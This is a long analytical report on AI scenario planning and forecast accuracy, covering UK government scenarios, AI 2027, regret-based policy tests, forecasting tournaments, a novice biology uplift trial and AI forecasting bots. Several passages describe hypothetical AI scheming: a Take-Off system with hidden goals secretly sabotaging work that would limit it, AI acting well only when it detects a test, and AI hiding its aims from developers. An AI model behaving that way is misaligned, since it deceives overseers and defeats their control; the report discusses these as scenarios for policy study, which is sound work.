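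AI is also equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents, people stay involved in most tasks, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, most users depend on two American companies, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. AI in this second scenario generally does what its operators want, so much of the harm comes from systems that work as intended.

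In Take-Off, the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The most advanced one has acquired hidden goals during training, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit it. The incidents look isolated, and repairs appear to succeed. Developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, so access is much more restricted than in Open Frontier, but security is worse. A policy that only limits who can use AI would therefore not address the main danger.

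Some important combinations are missing from the table. The only future with very capable AI is also the one with the worst security, so officials can't use these scenarios to examine a rapid take-off that stays under control. GO-Science points out that the set also lacks a future in which AI becomes very capable but law, limited access or distrust keeps most people from using it.

### What aged between 2023 and 2026

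An annex to the 2026 set matches each new scenario to its closest predecessor.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Changes that the annex explains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up, adoption down from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
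| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the ends of the scales have moved. In Knife's Edge, one of the two most advanced scenarios in the 2023 set, a developer claims to have built artificial general intelligence, and its system can work on a task for days or weeks. In the 2026 set, even the slowest trajectory includes AI that completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. That trajectory may already be too cautious for 2030, since leading models could reportedly do tasks that take a person a work week by late 2026.

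Of the scenarios, AI Disappoints has matched events least well. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and in 2025 delays to well-known products cause an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis. Instead, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. GO-Science kept a slow-progress scenario but moved the market correction to 2028. It also made the AI in the scenario more useful, reasoning that companies would keep finding uses for existing models even if progress slowed.

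Parts of the 2023 scenarios have already come true. In "Wild West", cheap, capable AI services from authoritarian states go on sale worldwide in 2025, which fits the Chinese firm DeepSeek's release of a low-cost model in January of that year. In "Knife's Edge", evaluators in 2030 can't tell whether an AI system behaves well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI's researchers were already measuring that problem in GPT-5.2. These two developments match different scenarios, which supports GO-Science's warning that the real future will mix elements of all five.

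An early test of the 2026 scenarios came in July, a month after GO-Science published them, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. GO-Science had included AI systems that attack others without their operators' consent in Open Frontier, where models are hard to monitor, and hinted at them in Take-Off. But these agents belonged to a leading developer that was testing them on its own systems. An official who expected such attacks only from open models or superhuman AI would not have anticipated this one.

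The 2023 set also deliberately left out largely benign futures. Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios excluded, and officials wanted hard cases on which to test their policies. GO-Science described the possible benefits separately, but readers may still take the five troubled futures as a prediction. The research company Thinks discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who found risks easier to imagine than benefits. GO-Science concedes that the choice of scenarios probably contributed to this, although participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any. It added Augmented Growth to the 2026 set to give a more balanced picture.

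### A single story with dates

Forecasters can also describe one possible future in detail and date its events. The AI Futures Project, a small group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. It has two endings, and in one AI wipes out humanity.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The dates roughly followed the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when he began writing. The story as a whole can still be improbable even if its timing is one person's central guess. A story with ten independent turns, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of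 happening as told. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so even the timing was in doubt at publication.

Astral Codex Ten argues for taking the story seriously partly because of an earlier one. In 2021, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years that turned out to be broadly right. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. This is a good record for such a detailed story, but people went back to it because it had done well, and nobody has counted the similar essays from 2021 that did badly.

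Because AI 2027 gives dates for its events, the AI Futures Project can check the story against what happens. GO-Science can hardly do the same with its scenarios, because they cover so many outcomes. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable quantities progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed. If that pace held throughout, the story's three years would take about 4.6 years, and the events it predicts for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

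The 65% averages very different quantities. One of the graders, replying to a reader of Second Thoughts, says that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story and their valuations were about on track. The figure for how much AI speeds up its developers' work was only 17%, but he attributes this mostly to a revised estimate of the starting point. To take an invented example, suppose the forecasters thought in 2025 that AI made research 20% faster and predicted 50% a year later. If they now put the speed-up at 25%, it has risen by 5 points instead of 30, or 17% of the predicted pace. But if they also now think the true figure in 2025 was 5%, it has risen by 20 points, or two-thirds of the predicted pace. The 17% would then be due more to an overestimate of the 2025 speed-up than to slow progress.

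The grading also covers only the first part of the story, which is the easiest to predict. Most of the events in 2025 continue trends that were already visible when the story was written, while the later events depend on AI systems doing most AI research and hiding their aims from their developers. Correctly predicting first-year revenue doesn't show that a story is right about either of these later developments.

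### Scenarios with forecasts, and disasters assumed in advance

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, took a third approach in AI Pathways by attaching forecasting questions to scenarios. Readers can then see which parts of a story forecasters find hard to believe. Suppose a story depends on a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI, and forecasters give such a treaty a 5% chance by the date in the story. By that forecast, the whole story is at most 5% likely, and may be far less likely, however natural the rest of it sounds.

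In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that something has already gone badly wrong and works backwards to how it happened. Harvard's Belfer Center used this method in 2026 to study AI-enabled terrorism. As an invented example, suppose it is 2028 and a man has killed 60 people with a poison he made with an AI model's help. For that to have happened, the model must have answered his questions, a supplier must have sold him the ingredients, and nobody can have noticed that he was doing both. Someone could have stopped him at each of these points, so the group ends with a list of safeguards to check.

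A pre-mortem resembles a fault tree without the probabilities. Its advantage is as much social as logical, because people can discuss how a disaster could happen without first arguing that it will. The same feature makes it a weak guide to spending, since a group could run equally convincing pre-mortems on a poisoning, a power cut and a stock market crash and still not know which to prevent first.

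### Testing a policy

GO-Science suggests testing a policy by taking it through each scenario and asking what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what officials should start, stop or change now. Officials can also add shocks, such as a safety check that clears an AI system that later proves dangerous in a use nobody tested.

Putting numbers on the results makes disagreements easier to see. Suppose a government is deciding what to do about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals. It can wait, prepare by paying for better defences, or restrict access to the most capable models. The table uses invented figures to show the total loss in billions of pounds, including the damage and the cost of the policy.

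| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Prepare | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Restrict | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each policy is the best choice in one of the futures. One way to choose is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for that future. If progress is rapid, restricting loses 3 and waiting loses 10, so waiting has a regret of 7. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Another way is to weight each loss by the probability of that future and choose the policy with the lowest total. The next table shows these totals for a 60% chance of slow progress, 30% of steady progress and 10% of rapid progress.

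| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if steady | Regret if rapid | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Prepare | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Restrict | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

Preparing minimizes the maximum regret but not the expected loss, which is slightly lower for waiting because rapid progress is unlikely. Savage's regret rule doesn't take that probability into account. If slow progress remains twice as likely as steady progress, preparing has the lowest expected loss once the chance of rapid progress exceeds about 14%, and restricting becomes the best choice only above 47%. Two ministers who put the chance at 20% and 40% can therefore agree to prepare.

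Looking for such thresholds is the main idea of robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast and use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of futures. They search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails, then change it to deal with them. The last step is to ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. A person can do all this on paper for three futures, but when many factors are uncertain, the computer may find a dangerous combination that people in a workshop didn't think to write up.

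The improved policy is often one that changes as evidence arrives. Suppose the government prepares now but restricts access if it sees signs of rapid progress, and this lowers the loss in the rapid future from 6 to 4. The expected loss then falls to 2.2, the same as for waiting, and the largest regret falls to 2.

Such a plan depends on a warning sign that is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose the chance of AI doing most month-long software projects by the end of 2027 is 5% if progress is slow, 40% if it is steady and 90% if it is rapid. Seeing this happen would raise the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 37.5%. Preparing would then have an expected loss of 3.5, restricting 3.75 and waiting 5.75, so restricting would have become nearly as good as preparing. This kind of warning works for capabilities, which developers like to announce. It would work badly for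 the hidden goals in Take-Off, where the AI system conceals the evidence.

### How the choice of futures affects the answer

The largest-regret rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which futures and policies are in the table. If the government leaves out the slow future, the largest regrets become 7 for waiting, 3 for preparing and 2 for restricting, so the rule selects restricting. This happens even though none of the losses has changed, because the government is no longer counting the losses from restrictions if AI progressed slowly.

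The 2023 set of five scenarios contained no largely benign future, so tests based on it were likely to favour strong measures. GO-Science used it to identify "low regret" actions, such as training people to use AI and building international cooperation, because they would help in all five scenarios. It didn't calculate regret in Savage's sense, and an action that helps in five troubled futures might still waste money in a good one. The UK health department later tested its plans against only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI was coming and that the important question was how the health service would use it. That may be right, but the department couldn't see which plans would waste money in Slow Burn.

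Adding a policy can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes a complete ban on advanced AI, which would lose 9 in the slow and steady futures and nothing in the rapid one. The largest regrets become 10 for waiting, 6 for preparing, 5 for restricting and 9 for the ban. Restricting then beats preparing, even though the ban isn't chosen and the losses from the other three policies haven't changed. Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because each policy's score depends only on its own losses. An official who uses regret should therefore check whether the same policy wins without an extreme option.

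### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

GO-Science declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says nobody can resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. *Three Big Ideas #63*, a comment on the 2026 scenarios by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, adds that probabilities would tempt officials to plan only for the most likely scenario and lose the benefit of having five. The think tank still wants every scenario to be plausible, and criticises a chart by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas on that ground.

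When scenarios come without probabilities, readers supply their own, often without noticing. A natural default is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. The 2026 set has two stories of slow progress, two of continued progress and one of take-off, so this default gives take-off a 20% chance. If the team had split Take-Off into two stories, it would have been 33%. In the hospital example, giving the three futures probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% makes the expected loss 2.8 for preparing and 3.6 for waiting, so the reader would prefer to prepare because of how many stories the team happened to write.

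GO-Science also makes judgements about likelihood outside the scenarios. In its key findings, it says that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. This is hard to reconcile with the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete. If GO-Science considers Open Frontier less likely than the other scenarios, it would help officials to know that.

Another problem is that people can overestimate the probability of a detailed story, because detail makes it easier to believe. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the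 higher probability, although an invasion was only one of many ways relations could have ended. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake, since it uses invented memos and meetings to explain how each step leads to the next.

GO-Science's scenarios also overlap, and the world could move from one to another before 2030, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

A sensible compromise is to leave the stories without numbers and forecast a few measurable conditions that determine which policy is best. In the hospital example, officials need to know whether the chance of rapid progress, clearly defined and by a set date, is above or below about 14%. They don't need the probability of GO-Science's full Take-Off story. A panel may be able to place the chance above or below 14% even if its members disagree about the exact figure. If their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold,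 officials at least know which disagreement affects the decision.

### Whether the exercises change decisions

There is little evidence that scenario exercises change what governments do. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful enough to ask for, but a department can run a workshop without changing its policies.

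The health department's project is the most detailed example in the 2026 report. The team extended three of the scenarios further into the future and examined what each would mean for patients, staff and equal access to care. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and analysed the transcripts by theme. According to the report, the interviews led the team to refine the scenarios. The report doesn't mention any health policy that changed as a result.

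The Canadian government's central department, the Privy Council Office, ran a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of it. Participants came from government, academia and business, so the exercise may have brought together people who would need to know one another in a crisis. That would be a benefit even if no policy changed, but a published report is poor evidence that it happened.

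As with Shell in the 1970s, nobody knows what these governments would have done without the exercises. A government could get better evidence cheaply by having each team write down, before and after an exercise, what it would decide and how much it would spend. If half the teams spent the same day reading ordinary briefings instead, the difference between the groups would estimate what the scenarios added. It would still take years to learn whether the changed decisions were better.

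## How accurate probability forecasts have been

Many forecasts about AI can now be scored because their dates have passed. The results so far come from a few surveys and one laboratory trial, and they are mixed. They don't cover the catastrophes that most worried the forecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an outcome by mid-2025.

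Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the best AI scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, and specialists had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. Over the four questions, the probabilities averaged 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for specialists.

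The same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to get all four questions wrong. This makes the errors closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500.

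Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

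Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions make the no-change rule look more useful for studying catastrophes than it is, because a rule that predicts no disaster every year gets a nearly perfect score until a disaster happens.

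Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If three people forecast a price of $3, $5 and $10 and it turns out to be $6, their average error is $2.67, but their median is off by $1. There was weak evidence that the tournament's medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

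The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the tournament did not show whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. One explanation is that predicting hydrogen prices and predicting human extinction take different skills. Another is that 38 questions are too few to separate skill from luck. Either way, neither people who think AI very dangerous nor those who don't can cite the tournament as evidence that they forecast better.

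The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to predict AI progress over the following year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through X and AI Digest's newsletter, and they were not typical even of people who work on AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

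Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate than those of the 2022 tournament. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems (a forecast of 1.1 and a result of 1.13, where 1 is the level of a human expert), and on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (40% and 40.7%). They were too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% and 72.6%), and too high on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% and 80.9%). The largest error was on the security benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

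Some of this success came from timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 of the forecasters, 275 of whom answered after that announcement. So for most of them, the forecast of 40% meant predicting a rise of 16 percentage points rather than 38.

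A few dozen people explained their answers, and their explanations suggest two mistakes that may account for the Cybench result. Some people assumed that the benchmark would be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others may have been right about the models' abilities but wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a security test for fear of more scrutiny.

The forecasters who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the scores do little to show which group has the better date. The scores also don't show how much more than a high benchmark score human-level intelligence requires. The AI Futures Project remarks that the world would naively seem to be on track for 2030, since that was the forecasters' median date and their benchmark predictions were about right.

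The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score it.)

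The forecasters were furthest off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December 2024 the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the error, and faster growth than the median forecast implied accounts for the rest.

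Public concern grew much less than forecasters predicted. The median forecaster thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%.

### Early results for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of specialists and superforecasters has also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

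A reader commented that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. When the survey began, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 only about 5% of the time. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This result exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached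 the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

To grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the 80% horizon would have to double about every seven months. That is close to METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019, but much slower than the doubling every 131 days that METR found for the 50% horizon of models since 2023. At that faster rate, the 80% horizon would reach nearly six hours by the same date. The panel may have deliberately chosen the longer trend, since the recent growth could have been temporary. The forecasting question is still open, and because METR changed its tasks again in November, the organisers may have to decide which version of the tasks counts.

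The same panel's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Nearly all of these forecasts concern what AI systems can do by themselves. The Active Site trial, which Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict, instead measured what AI helps people do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's design and results.

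The 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before learning which group they were in.

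The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers registered this measure in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one after seeing the data. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

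The success rate was 5.2% with AI (four of 77 people) and 6.6% without it (five of 76). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which was even more optimistic about the novices than the median forecast. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

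Parry and colleagues report median forecasts of a 27% success rate for the group with AI and 12% for the group without. The 27% forecast was clearly too high. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13% for the true success rate. The 12% forecast lies inside the interval for the group without AI, which is about 2% to 15%. The two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is also inside the trial's interval. So the forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed, but the trial doesn't show whether they overestimated AI's relative effect.

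Other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pools the tasks estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers built this model after seeing that the main result was uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it still gives some reason to doubt a very large effect.

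Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a novice could hardly recognise the mistakes. In the cell task, participants who used the models more did not succeed more often. An AI model can therefore answer an expert's question well and still be of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. This may be why AISI found a large effect on writing a feasible protocol, while this trial found no effect on carrying out the work.

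The trial may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the researchers provided. But an attacker in 2026 would have better models and might be more skilled at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### What the forecasters learned from the trial

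Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. However, with only 17 virologists in the survey, none of the differences between kinds of forecaster was statistically significant.

After the result, the panel's median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are modest, given that most of the panel had expected several times as many novices to succeed with AI. The estimates may have changed little because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and because nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

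The panel also revised its forecasts for later trials, and now expects 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. That is very slow growth, and both figures are well below the 27% it had predicted for 2025. The revision may have been right, but the panel may also have overcorrected, especially if better models can explain a mistake from a photograph or detect that a novice has asked the wrong question.

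### Whether the errors form a pattern

The table collects the main results. Forecasts for the 2022 tournament are averages, and the rest are medians.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI test results by mid-2025 (2022 tournament) | 9.7% (superforecasters), 24.6% (specialists) | All four happened | Too low |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
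| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Still open |
| OpenAI raises its weapons rating in 2025 | 30% | It did | Too low |
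| Revenue of three AI developers, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| Novices with only the internet who do | 12% | 6.6% | Too high, but within chance |

There is little evidence that forecasters reliably underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects on the world. If they did, a risk analyst could correct for these errors by raising a panel's forecasts of capability and lowering its forecasts of harm.

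The capability rows are not separate cases, because the same people answered several questions about the same year. Counting each group of forecasters once leaves four cases. The 2022 tournament, the institute's regular panel and the participants in the biorisk study all underestimated progress. The biorisk participants expected models to match virologists years later than the models did. The AI Digest forecasters were about right overall. People who expect very fast progress can also overestimate it. *AI 2027* did so, as measured progress reached only about 65% of the speed in its scenario.

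Only three cases concern effects in the world: revenue, public concern and the trial. Forecasts were much too low for revenue and too high for the other two. If errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be a 50% chance of at least two of the three forecasts being too high. Revenue, which contradicts the rule that forecasts of such effects are too high, is also arguably the best of the three measures of how much people use AI.

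Some rows could be classed as either capability or effects. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's higher weapons rating as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much models help non-experts. But the rating is a developer's judgement about its own model, whereas the trial counted people who completed the work, mostly using earlier models. The rating supports the rule if it is classed as capability, but if it is classed as an effect, the four effects cases are evenly split.

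A simpler explanation also fits most of the table. Forecasters who are unsure tend to expect moderate change, so they underestimate fast changes and overestimate slow ones. AI scores and revenue rose quickly, while hydrogen prices, carbon capture and public concern moved slowly or in the wrong direction. If this explanation is right, forecasts of AI's effects will be too low once those effects speed up. The trial may also reflect a more general tendency to overestimate the effects of treatments, since Hong and colleagues cite research that found it in social science forecasts unrelated to AI.

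Researchers could test the rule by asking the same people to predict a model's score on a biology benchmark and the result of a trial in which novices use that model. They would then need to repeat this for several models and fields. Until someone does this, analysts have little basis for adjusting a panel's estimate of harm up or down.

### AI systems as forecasters

Good human forecasters are scarce, and hiring a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI system can answer hundreds of questions in a day. Whether it appears to forecast as well as the best people depends partly on how researchers run the comparison.

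In a backtest, a system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before they happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, based mainly on a backtest. Backtests are fast and repeatable, but answers can leak in. The model may have seen the outcome in its training data, or a search engine may return an article with the wrong date. If a system with a true Brier score of 0.120 gets one question in ten exactly right because the answers leaked, its score improves to 0.108. That is better than the score of a human team that earned 0.110 without leaked answers.

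Live tournaments avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of 0 means that the teams are equal, and a negative score means that the bots are behind. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in the spring of 2026, when Metaculus had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

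The latest result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the bots a score of −0.26 against the pros, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The two figures imply a 95% interval from about 6.5 points behind to 6 points ahead. The bots have therefore closed most of the 2025 gap, but the result does not show whether either team is now better. Pros still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the previous season.

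Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. An AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning one season among hundreds of entrants takes some luck, so three places in the top five are stronger evidence of the bots' skill than the single win. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close.

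The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about future events. The institute compares their forecasts with those that superforecasters made on different questions in 2024, using a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

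In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. It also objects that many of the questions suit a machine. For example, one of the "market" questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends largely on climate data.

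The most serious objection is that systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that clearly beat the market price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. A system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by repeating the market price. That would be useful where an active market exists, but hardly any markets cover the questions that a risk analyst most needs answered.

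Superforecasters had expected AI to take longer. In a survey published in February 2026, their median date for an AI system to beat them on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many respondents thought such a win would mean little, partly because ForecastBench tests several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually win by chance.

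The questions in these contests also differ from the ones that matter most for AI risk, many of which are conditional. An example is how much the chance of a major cyber attack would rise if a developer released a powerful model for anyone to download. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think the systems have since improved but still trail the best superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test.

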